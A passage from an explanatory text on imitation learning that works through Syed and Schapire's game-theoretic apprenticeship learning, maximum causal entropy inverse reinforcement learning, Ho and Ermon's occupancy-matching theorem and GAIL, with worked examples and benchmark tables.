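5. Multiply each $W_i$ by $\beta^{x_i}$, where $x_i = \left((1-\gamma)\, g_t(i) + 2\right)/4$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are $T$ policies, and return the mixed policy that picks each of them with probability $1/T$.

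The formula in step 5 only rescales the lead per step from the range −2 to 2 to the range 0 to 1. Because $\beta$ is less than 1, relative weight shifts from features on which the learner does well to those on which it does badly.

With $T = 1{,}000$ in the driving example, $\beta$ is about 0.964. The weights start equal, which makes cautious driving the best reply. Cautious driving is slower than the expert, so speed gains a little weight each round. By round 30 its weight has passed 7/13, and fast driving becomes the better reply. From then on the algorithm switches between the two. In all, it picks fast driving 449 times and cautious driving 551 times. The resulting mixture beats the expert by 0.069 in speed and 0.086 in safety, close to the exact solution's margin of 0.077.

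The average works for two reasons. In each round the learner gives the best reply to $w_t$, so its winnings $w_t \cdot g_t$ are at least $v^*$. And since the reward player has little regret, no fixed weights would have kept the learner's average winnings much lower. The mixture's lead in each feature is the average of its leads over the rounds, so

$$\min_{w}\; w \cdot (\mu(\psi) - \mu_E) \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \cdot g_t - \text{Regret}_T \;\ge\; v^* - \text{Regret}_T.$$

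For payoffs between 0 and 1, Syed's thesis shows that the regret is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln k / T} + \ln k / T$, which shrinks towards 0 as the number of rounds $T$ grows.

The argument applies to the mixture but not, in general, to the latest policy. In the example, the latest policy is always either fast or cautious, so it is worse than the expert in one respect. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which both players use multiplicative weights to play rock-paper-scissors. Their average strategies converge to the equilibrium while their current strategies spiral away from it. The same problem arises when both players are neural networks.

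### How many rounds and demonstrations it takes

Syed and Schapire's theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the mixed policy satisfies $V(\psi) \ge V(\pi_E) + v^* - \epsilon$ if the number of rounds $T$ and the number of demonstrations $m$ satisfy

$$T \ge \frac{9 \ln k}{2\,(\epsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}, \qquad m \ge \frac{2}{(\epsilon'(1-\gamma))^2} \ln \frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Here $\epsilon'$ is a third of what remains of $\epsilon$ after allowing for other errors. These come from imperfect reinforcement learning, inexact feature expectations, demonstrations of finite length, and a true reward that is not quite a weighted sum of the features. Because the errors are added together, a slightly worse reinforcement learning program weakens the guarantee only slightly.

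For ten features, $\epsilon'(1-\gamma) = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem as stated requires about 1,036 rounds and 1,198 demonstrations. Even with no other errors, this guarantees the game value only to within 0.3 per step, because $\epsilon$ is three times $\epsilon'$. The proof in Syed's thesis also seems to omit a factor of 4 when it reverses the rescaling of step 5. Restoring it would raise the number of rounds sixteenfold, to about 16,600.

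Either way, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 10 features to 1,000 triples the rounds, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows faster than the number of features. The required precision has a larger effect, since halving $\epsilon'$ quadruples both the rounds and the demonstrations.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) class this result as slow, because the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations. They studied a version of the game that adds a bonus for randomness in the policy. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they proved that the divergence between the learner's trajectories and the expert's, beyond what the reward class makes unavoidable, falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The two rates are not directly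 comparable, because divergence measures resemblance to the expert rather than value.

All this assumes that the learner can predict the effects of its actions. For cases where it cannot, Syed and Schapire sketched a cautious alternative. The learner estimates transition probabilities from the demonstrations wherever the expert went often enough, and treats every other action as leading to a dead end. The number of demonstrations required grows with the cube of the number of states.

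### Three learners on a simulated highway

Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with the projection algorithm on a three-lane highway with random traffic. The speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three possible speeds. A second feature was 0 when the car touched another car and 1/2 otherwise, and a third was 0 when the car was on the grass and 1/2 otherwise. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. Another drove as slowly as possible, tried to hit other cars and left the road on purpose.

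| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game, with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm copied both experts faithfully, including the one that was trying to crash. A policy could easily do better than the bad expert on every feature at once, so the game value was positive and the learner in the game could ignore the demonstrations.

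The fast expert drove at top speed, so the learner could not beat it on speed and the game value was 0. The learner still cut collisions by more than half, which the guarantee did not require. It could not slow down to avoid the rest, because it would then have done worse than the expert if only speed mattered. Syed's thesis offers an explanation. Many strategies can tie on the worst feature, and under certain conditions on the game matrix, multiplicative weights settles on one that also does as well as possible on the next worst feature, and so on.

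### Planning for the worst without an expert

For the last row of the table, Syed and Schapire replaced the expert's feature expectations with zeros. The game becomes

$$\max_{\psi} \min_{w}\; w \cdot \mu(\psi),$$

and the learner now maximises its lowest total on any feature. Nothing in this problem involves imitation. It is planning for the worst case when the reward is only partly known.

Four years earlier, McMahan, Gordon and Blum studied planning problems of this type in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. In their main example, a robot playing laser tag has to reach a goal while an adversary hides sensors along the way. Each placement of the sensors gives a different cost function, and the robot's best plan is a probability distribution over routes. They also describe a contest for welding robots in which one judge scores speed, another power consumption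 and a third precision. Any judge can eliminate an entrant, so the safest entry is the one whose lowest score is highest.

On the highway, the learner without an expert drove as fast as it could without risking a collision. At top speed it might have hit a car, and the true reward might have counted only collisions. But the worst case alone does not fully explain the choice, because a slow car that hit nothing and stayed on the road would have scored 1/2 on every feature, so its lowest score would have been just as good.

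The learner with no expert hit no cars, while the one that watched the fast expert hit one every two seconds, so the reckless demonstration was worse than none. The learner has to do at least as well as the expert on every feature, in case the reward depends on only one of them.

The comparison between features also depends on their units. In the earlier example, suppose the designer halves every safety score. The learner then drives fast with probability 8/19 (42%) instead of 6/13 (46%). On the old scales, it leads the expert by 0.053 in speed and 0.105 in safety. It drives more carefully because the new scale halves its measured lead in safety, so it needs a larger actual lead to compensate. Syed raises the same problem with kilometres and miles per hour. The learner is guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert in any units, but the choice of units affects how it divides its improvement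 among the features.

### Solving the whole game as one linear program

Multiplicative weights avoids the enormous matrix by solving a reinforcement learning problem in every round. Syed and colleagues found a way to avoid the rounds as well. A linear program maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, and the game takes that form if the learner chooses an occupancy measure instead of a mixture of policies:

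$$\max_{B,\, \rho}\; B \quad \text{subject to} \quad B \le \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, \phi_i(s) - \mu_{E,i} \quad \text{for every feature } i,$$

where $\rho$ also has to be non-negative and satisfy the flow equations that every occupancy measure obeys. The number $B$ can be no larger than the learner's smallest lead, so maximising it solves the game. The solution is an occupancy measure, from which the learner can read off a single ordinary policy. McMahan and colleagues had already written their planning problem as a similar program, with a variable for the highest cost that the adversary could impose.

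For 100 states and 5 actions, the linear program has 500 unknown occupancies instead of $10^{70}$ columns. Syed and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 95% of the expert's value on gridworlds. On a 256-by-256 grid with 64 features, the linear program took 589 seconds and the fastest version of multiplicative weights took 1,470. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features, they took 11 and 1,128 seconds. But the linear program needs the full transition probabilities and a variable for every state-action pair, while multiplicative weights can use any reinforcement learning method, including those that learn by trial and error.

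The two methods also differed in how well their policies performed. In a driving simulator, the team created three experts, each of which was the best possible on one feature and mediocre on the other two. They scored the learned policies under 10,000 random sets of weights. Multiplicative weights beat the experts by 19% to 39% on average, while the linear program beat them by only 7% to 15%. Both methods have the same guarantee, but it is weak here because an expert that is the best possible on one feature makes the game value 0. Any policy that does at least as well as the expert on every feature then solves the linear program, and nothing in the program favours the better ones.

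Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, later solved the game from sampled transitions instead of a full model. Their method also lets the designer supply a rough guess at the whole reward function instead of only the signs of the features. An extra term in the payoff keeps the reward player close to that guess, and without this term the method reduces to the ordinary game. They remark that even listing the features is generally difficult.

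A designer who doesn't know which features matter could give each state-action pair its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 otherwise. A policy's feature expectations are then its occupancy measure. All occupancy measures sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so no policy can visit every pair more often than the expert does. The game value is therefore 0, and the learner's only optimal strategy is to match the expert's occupancy measure exactly.

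## Why inverse reinforcement learning amounts to matching the expert's occupancy

When the list of features is short, many policies match the expert. Suppose the car in the driving example has a fourth style, moderate driving, which scores 0.5 for both speed and safety. Driving moderately on every trip matches the expert's averages, as does the earlier mixture of fast, cautious and poor driving, or any blend of the two. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers all of these, and their algorithm returns whichever it reaches first.

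Rewards are also ambiguous, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. A rule from statistics for choosing among the matching policies helped with both problems. Ho and Ermon later used a version of it to prove that inferring a reward and then optimising it is equivalent to matching the expert's occupancy measure.

### Choosing the least committed match

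*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied Jaynes's 1957 principle of choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the known facts. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how unpredictable a random choice is. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. A distribution with lower entropy would favour some paths over others without any basis in the expert's features.

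If actions have no random effects, the resulting distribution has a simple form. A path $\zeta$ whose features add up to $f_\zeta$ has probability

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(w)},$$

where $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. To find the weights, the algorithm repeatedly adds a small multiple of the expert's average features minus the learner's, until the two agree. These weights also give the demonstrations the highest probability that a model of this form can give them.

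In the example with four driving styles, if each trip counts as a single choice, the weights are 0.84 for speed and 1.04 for safety. The learner drives fast on 27% of trips, cautiously on 34%, moderately on 26% and poorly on 13%. Poor driving has the lowest reward but still occurs because the formula gives every option a probability above zero.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted this kind of model to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. The road map had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. After training on a fifth of the trips, the model predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their starting points and destinations. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route on average, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 75.3% for a max-margin method.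 The improvement is modest, but the model also gives a probability for every route, which the max-margin method cannot do.

### Causal entropy

The formula for paths does not work well when actions have uncertain results, because a path then depends on luck as well as choice. The 2008 paper used an approximation that multiplies $\exp(w \cdot f_\zeta)$ by the transition probabilities. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example of how this can fail. An agent can take a long, safe route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that is equally likely to end at the goal or in a state worth −100. The shortcut is much worse on average, but the approximation treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can choose for a penalty of $\log 2$, about 0.69. It can therefore predict that the agent will take the shortcut if later rewards are discounted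 heavily enough.

In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) solved this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices. With discounting, the causal entropy of a policy is

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bigl(-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\bigr)\right].$$

"Causal" means that each action may depend on what the agent has already seen, but not on what happens later. A deterministic policy has causal entropy 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that tosses a fair coin between two actions at every step has causal entropy $10 \log 2$, or about 6.9. The problem is now

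$$\max_{\pi}\; H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu(\pi) = \mu_E.$$

Its solution looks like ordinary reinforcement learning with a softened maximum. For the reward $R = w \cdot \phi$,

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a),$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\bigl(Q(s,a) - V(s)\bigr).$$

The last formula is a softmax, in which each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its $Q$. The average over next states now comes before the exponential, so the shortcut's 50% risk of losing 100 counts in full.

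This policy also solves a second zero-sum game. A predictor assigns a probability to each action the expert might take next, and an opponent chooses the expert's behaviour from all those that match the known feature expectations. The predictor loses $-\log p$ when the expert takes an action that the predictor gave probability $p$. Ziebart and colleagues proved that the policy with maximum causal entropy minimises the predictor's worst-case expected loss.

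The policy can also match an expert who makes mistakes, because it does not have to be strictly optimal for any reward. The team simulated five noisy attempts to hover a helicopter. No reward that the max-margin method could choose made this flying optimal, and the method's controller performed poorly. The controller that was optimal for the reward learned with causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to very large populations of interacting agents.

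### What reinforcement learning returns after inverse reinforcement learning

Ho and Ermon dropped the list of features and let the reward be any function of states and actions. With so much freedom the reward player could easily overfit a few demonstrations, so they charged it a fee $\psi(R)$ for choosing the reward $R$. The function $\psi$ is a regulariser, and it has to be convex, which means that the fee for an average of two rewards is at most the average of their fees. With rewards in place of their costs, inverse reinforcement learning is the problem

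$$\tilde R \in \arg\min_{R} \left\{ \psi(R) + \max_{\pi} \bigl[ H(\pi) + V_R(\pi) \bigr] - V_R(\pi_E) \right\}.$$

Apart from the fee, this finds the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best that a learner with an entropy bonus could do. Reinforcement learning with the same bonus then turns $\tilde R$ into a policy $\tilde\pi$. Ho and Ermon's theorem describes that policy without mentioning a reward:

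$$\tilde\pi = \arg\min_{\pi} \left\{ \psi^*(\rho_E - \rho_\pi) - H(\pi) \right\},$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure. The learner ends up with a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, with some preference for randomness. The choice of regulariser determines what counts as close.

The function $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$. For any function $f$,

$$f^*(x) = \sup_{y} \left\{ x \cdot y - f(y) \right\},$$

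where "sup" is the maximum, or the limit that the values approach if they never reach a maximum. Here $x$ is the gap between the two occupancy measures and $y$ is a reward function. The product $x \cdot y$ is then the expert's lead over the learner under that reward, and $\psi^*$ is the largest lead the reward player can obtain after paying the fee.

Two examples with a single number $y$ show how the penalty $f$ affects $f^*$. If $f(y) = 0$ for every $y$, then $f^*(x)$ is 0 at $x = 0$ and infinite elsewhere, because $y$ can multiply any nonzero gap $x$ without limit. If $f(y)$ is 0 for $y$ between −1 and 1 and infinite outside that range, then $f^*(x) = |x|$, an ordinary distance.

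### The proof

The proof treats the problem as a game in which the learner chooses an occupancy measure $\rho$ and the reward player chooses $R$. The learner's payoff is

$$L(\rho, R) = \bar H(\rho) + \psi(R) + \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\bigl(\rho(s,a) - \rho_E(s,a)\bigr),$$

where $\bar H(\rho)$ is the causal entropy of the policy that belongs to $\rho$.

1. Replace policies with occupancy measures. This requires finite sets of states and actions, for which the two correspond one to one. The flow equations are linear, so the occupancy measures form a closed, bounded and convex set.
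2. Check the shape of the payoff. For a fixed reward it is strictly concave in $\rho$, so a blend of two different occupancy measures earns more than the average of what they earn separately. For a fixed $\rho$ it is convex in $R$, because $\psi$ is convex.
3. Swap the order of play. A generalisation of von Neumann's theorem gives $\min_R \max_\rho L = \max_\rho \min_R L$ for payoffs of this shape. At least one player's set of options has to be closed and bounded, and the learner's is.
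4. Find the saddle point. Let $\tilde R$ be the reward player's best choice when it moves first, and $\rho_A$ the learner's best choice when it moves first. Because the two values are equal, these choices form a saddle point, so $\rho_A$ is a best response to $\tilde R$. This step requires that a best reward $\tilde R$ exists.
5. Use uniqueness. Reinforcement learning with the reward $\tilde R$ also finds a best response to $\tilde R$. A strictly concave function has only one maximum, so the answer must be $\rho_A$.
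6. Work out $\rho_A$. Against a known $\rho$, the reward player can bring the part of the payoff that depends on $R$ down to $-\psi^*(\rho_E - \rho)$. The learner therefore maximises $\bar H(\rho) - \psi^*(\rho_E - \rho)$, which is the theorem.

The first step matters because the problem is not concave in the action probabilities. Changing the policy in one state also changes how often the learner reaches other states. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the term "hidden convexity" for the structure that appears once occupancy measures replace policies.

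The fifth step would fail without the entropy bonus. In the driving game of the previous section, the reward player's best weights made fast and cautious driving equally good. Reinforcement learning with those weights could return fast driving on every trip, which is less safe than the expert's driving. The right reward alone is therefore not enough to recover the right policy. Entropy is one of several ways to break such ties. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proved that any strictly convex penalty on the action probabilities is also strictly convex in the occupancy measure, so the optimal occupancy measure is still unique.

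### Rewards as prices

If the fee is constant, the reward player can use any reward at no extra cost. Any difference in occupancy then costs the learner an unlimited amount, so the theorem reduces to

$$\max_{\rho}\; \bar H(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(s,a) = \rho_E(s,a) \;\text{ for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Only one occupancy measure satisfies these constraints, namely the expert's. The reward $R(s,a)$ is the dual variable, or Lagrange multiplier, of the constraint for that pair. It acts as a price, in this case a payment that the learner receives for each visit. If the learner visits a pair less often than the expert does, the payment goes up, and if it visits too often, the payment goes down:

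$$R(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. At the right prices, a learner that is free to do anything chooses to behave like the expert.

This procedure is called dual ascent, and Ho and Ermon point out that classic inverse reinforcement learning algorithms are a form of it. It takes a lot of computation because every change to the reward function means solving another reinforcement learning problem.

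The smallest possible example has one state, two actions and $\gamma = 0$, so that occupancies are simply action probabilities. Suppose the expert chooses the first action 80% of the time. For any rewards $(r_1, r_2)$, the learner's best policy is their softmax, and the reward player has to minimise

$$\log\left(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\right) - 0.8\, r_1 - 0.2\, r_2.$$

The derivative with respect to $r_1$ is the learner's probability of taking the first action minus 0.8. It is zero when $r_1 - r_2 = \log 4$. The rewards $(\log 0.8, \log 0.2)$, or about $(-0.22, -1.61)$, satisfy this condition, and they still do if the same constant is added to both. The softmax of these rewards is $(0.8, 0.2)$, so the learner recovers the expert's policy.

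Dual ascent approaches the expert's occupancy gradually. With both rewards at zero, the learner takes each action half the time. The first action's probability is 0.3 below its target and the second's is 0.3 above, so with $\alpha = 1$ the rewards become $(0.3, -0.3)$ and the learner takes the first action 65% of the time. The next two rounds raise this to 71% and 75%. The rewards approach $(0.69, -0.69)$, which is the solution above with 0.92 added to each reward.

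In larger problems too, with an entropy bonus of this size, $R(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ is always one solution, and the others differ from it only by adjustments that leave the best policy unchanged. Such a reward restates the expert's behavior and may not describe what the expert wants.

The example also shows when the fourth step of the proof fails. If the expert always chose the first action, the second would need a reward of $\log 0$, which is minus infinity. A larger gap between the rewards would bring the learner closer to the expert, but no finite gap would make them match. Ziebart and colleagues avoided this case in 2010 by assuming that every action has a positive probability.

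### Recovering the methods of 2004 and 2007

The two earlier methods correspond to using the indicator function of a reward class as the penalty, which is zero for rewards in the class and infinite for all others.

| Rewards that are free | What $\psi^*$ measures | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|
| All functions of state and action | 0 for an exact match, otherwise infinite | Exact occupancy matching |
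| $w \cdot \phi$ with $\lVert w \rVert_2 \le 1$ | $\lVert \mu_E - \mu(\pi) \rVert_2$ | Abbeel and Ng's feature matching |
| $w \cdot \phi$ with $w_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_i w_i = 1$ | $\max_i\, (\mu_{E,i} - \mu_i(\pi))$ | Syed and Schapire's game |

The second row follows because the reward player chooses weights that point in the direction of the gap. The third row gives the learner's largest shortfall on any feature. This is negative when the learner beats the expert on every feature, so it is not strictly a distance.

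The theorem adds an entropy bonus that neither original method had. Ho and Ermon note that multiplying all the allowed rewards by a large number makes the bonus relatively unimportant, and in the limit recovers the original objectives.

### Too few demonstrations for an exact match

A constant regularizer gives perfect imitation only if the learner knows the expert's occupancy measure exactly. In practice, the learner has a finite set of demonstrations, and in a large environment most state-action pairs never appear in them. The estimated occupancy of those pairs is zero, so an exact match would forbid the learner to visit them, even if the expert sometimes does. In the one-state example, three demonstrations have a 51% chance of showing only the first action, in which case an exact match would require the learner never to take the second.

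Sometimes no policy can match the estimate. Suppose a turn succeeds nine times in ten but happens to succeed in every demonstration. The estimate then includes no failed turns, but the learner's turns will sometimes fail under any policy.

The number of constraints is another obstacle. In Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, an exact match would mean satisfying 65,536 constraints, one for each pair of cell and action, instead of matching 64 averages. If the policy is a neural network, its parameters would have to satisfy all of them at once.

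An approximate match can still work well when the estimate is poor. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that minimises the total absolute difference between its occupancies and the estimated ones. Standard bounds limit the imitation gap by the error in the estimate, and for classical feature matching they become informative only when demonstrations outnumber state-action pairs. But in tasks where a wrong action leads to a dead end, such as a fall, the learner must avoid that action to reach the states that the expert visits later. By matching those later states, it can learn the right action even in states missing from the demonstrations. For such tasks, Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the gap that does not grow with task length. They also found tasks without such links between states, where the gap can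 grow in proportion to length.

### When the reward class is too small

Restricting the reward class makes the problem manageable, because the learner has to match the expert only on what the allowed rewards can measure. For 64 features between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.1 per step and 95% confidence, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound for a class with limited weights is about 25,000 demonstrations. The learner then comes within that tolerance of the expert's combined reward and entropy, and its action probabilities are also close to the expert's in the states the expert visits. This guarantee assumes that the expert's policy is optimal for some reward in the class, with the entropy bonus included.

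If the class contains no such reward, the learner may not imitate the expert at all. Suppose the features are speed and safety as before, and the expert signals before every lane change. If signalling affects neither feature, every allowed reward is the same whether or not the learner signals, and the entropy bonus makes it signal at random. In the one-state example, a class that allowed only rewards between −0.3 and 0.3 would leave the learner choosing the first action 65% of the time, however many demonstrations it saw. Ho and Ermon write that apprenticeship learning forces the expert's policy to be encoded as an element of the reward class, and the learner cannot recover anything this encoding loses.

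Random signalling does no harm if the true reward counts only speed and safety. Syed and colleagues accepted that the learner's policy could be very different from the expert's, since they only wanted it to be at least as good. But if signalling matters and the designer forgot to list it as a feature, the guarantee doesn't cover the resulting harm. Ho and Ermon looked for a penalty on the reward function that would allow almost any reward without requiring an exact match to the expert's occupancy, and they derived one from the loss function of a classifier.

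## Generative adversarial imitation learning: a classifier as the reward

A classifier trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's can serve as the reward player. If the classifier separates the two easily, the learner's occupancy measure is still far from the expert's, and the classifier's output for each state-action pair shows where they differ. Ho and Ermon named their method generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, after generative adversarial networks, a technique for generating images.

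### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into data such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives a mixture of these pictures and real photographs, and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. If the generator's pictures have the same distribution as the photographs, no discriminator can do better than guessing.

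In GAIL, the policy replaces the generator, and the expert's state-action pairs replace the photographs. With images, a program can calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the discriminator's output, and use this to adjust the generator directly. But a policy's actions have their effects through an environment, such as a road or a robot's body, and the learner has no formula for those effects. GAIL therefore uses the discriminator's output as a reward and trains the policy with reinforcement learning.

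### From a fee on rewards to a classification loss

The derivation starts from the fee that the reward player pays for its choice of reward. Ho and Ermon allow any reward function that is positive everywhere, and set the fee at

$$\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}(R) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_E(s,a)\, g(R(s,a)), \qquad g(r) = r - \log\left(1 - e^{-r}\right).$$

The reward player incurs a penalty only for pairs that the expert visits. The penalty per visit is lowest at $r = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. It grows without limit as $r$ approaches zero, which discourages the reward player from giving the expert's behaviour almost no reward. For large rewards the penalty is about $r$, which cancels what the reward player would gain from the expert's visits. Unlike the reward classes of 2004 and 2007, this penalty allows any positive reward function. Requiring positive rewards seems harmless when episodes never end, because adding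 a constant to every reward then leaves the best policy unchanged.

The previous section's theorem says that the learner minimises the convex conjugate of the fee, apart from the entropy bonus. To work it out, let $D = 1 - e^{-R}$, which lies between 0 and 1, so that $R = -\log(1-D)$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}^*(\rho_E - \rho_\pi) &= \sup_R \sum_{s,a} \left[ (\rho_E - \rho_\pi) R - \rho_E \left( R - \log(1 - e^{-R}) \right) \right] \\
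&= \sup_R \sum_{s,a} \left[ \rho_E \log(1 - e^{-R}) - \rho_\pi R \right] \\
&= \sup_D \sum_{s,a} \left[ \rho_E \log D + \rho_\pi \log(1 - D) \right].
\end{aligned}$$

The last line is the standard score for a classifier in which $D(s,a)$ is the probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, so their $D$ is $1-D$ here.) The score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the classifier gave to the correct labels, and its negative is called the log loss. The reward player chooses the classifier that maximizes this score, and the learner chooses its policy to make that maximum as low as possible.

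For each pair, the derivative with respect to $D$ is zero when

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

Substituting this back gives a known measure of the difference between two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i / q_i)$, which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal and infinite if $p$ includes something that $q$ rules out. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

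$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) = \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \frac{\rho_\pi + \rho_E}{2}.$$

This is Ho and Ermon's definition; many authors halve both terms. It is 0 only when the distributions are identical, and reaches its maximum of $2 \log 2$, or about 1.386, when they do not overlap. If the occupancies are scaled to sum to 1, the best classifier's score is $D_{\mathrm{JS}} - 2\log 2$. The learner's problem is therefore

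$$\min_\pi \; D_{\mathrm{JS}}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the entropy bonus. Without the bonus, only an exact match achieves the minimum, which matching a short list of features could not ensure. But the learner can still visit pairs that never appear in the demonstrations. They cost it $\log 2$ per unit of occupancy, whereas exact matching would have forbidden them.

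### The discriminator in the one-state example

In the earlier example with one state and two actions, the expert chose the first action 80% of the time. The table shows the best discriminator and the resulting rewards for four possible learners.

| Learner's probabilities | $D$ for each action | Reward $-\log(1-D)$ | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.80, 0.20 | 1.61, 0.22 | 0.385 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.62, 0.29 | 0.96, 0.34 | 0.101 |
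| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0 |
| 1.0, 0.0 | 0.44, 1.00 | 0.59, unlimited | 0.150 |

In the first row, the learner's preferences are the reverse of the expert's, and the first action earns about seven times as much as the second. A learner that fully optimised this reward would always take the first action. That would overshoot the expert and lead to the last row, where the second action earns more. The learner therefore has to change gradually while the discriminator adjusts. Once the learner matches the expert, $D$ is one half everywhere and both actions earn the same reward.

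A discriminator that outputs one half proves that the learner matches the expert only if no better discriminator exists. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game in which a peg strikes a ball, GAIL trained smoothly but the learner played poorly. The discriminator's accuracy settled at 55–60%, with a loss of about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of pure guessing. Probing showed that its output fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball, so it had learned a real feature of expert play, but the output varied too little to be much use as a reward.

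### Training the two networks

For large environments, Ho and Ermon represent both the policy and the discriminator as neural networks and alternate between them:

1. Collect the expert's demonstrations, and start both networks with random parameters.
2. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs that it visits.
3. Adjust the discriminator by one gradient step, to raise $\log D$ on the expert's pairs and $\log(1-D)$ on the learner's.
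4. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$, and estimate the discounted total that follows each action.
5. Adjust the policy by one step to make actions with higher totals more likely, with the entropy bonus included.
6. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

Step 5 uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy's action probabilities can change in one step. It measures the change by the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over the states in the recorded runs. The limit keeps noise in the estimates from changing the policy too much, and it prevents jumps like the one from the first row of the table to the last.

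The 2004 and 2007 algorithms solved a whole reinforcement learning problem each time the reward changed. In generative adversarial imitation learning, the policy and the classifier each make one small update per round, in response to each other. Each round takes much less computation, but neither player ever plays its best response, so the earlier convergence proofs do not apply.

### Nine control tasks

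Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid robot run. They used each task's true reward to train the expert with TRPO and to score the results, but withheld it from the imitators. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs.

GAIL was compared with three baselines. One was behavioural cloning, trained until its error on held-out data stopped falling. The other two used GAIL's alternating scheme but replaced the discriminator, one with the reward class of Abbeel and Ng (feature matching) and the other with that of Syed and Schapire (the feature game). All the policies had the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units. GAIL and the two baselines that shared its scheme had the same amount of interaction with the environment. The table gives average scores on six of the tasks with the smallest set of demonstrations.

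| Task (demonstrations) | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | Feature game | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (1) | 200 | 72 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah (4) | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper (4) | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker (4) | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant (4) | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid (80) | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |

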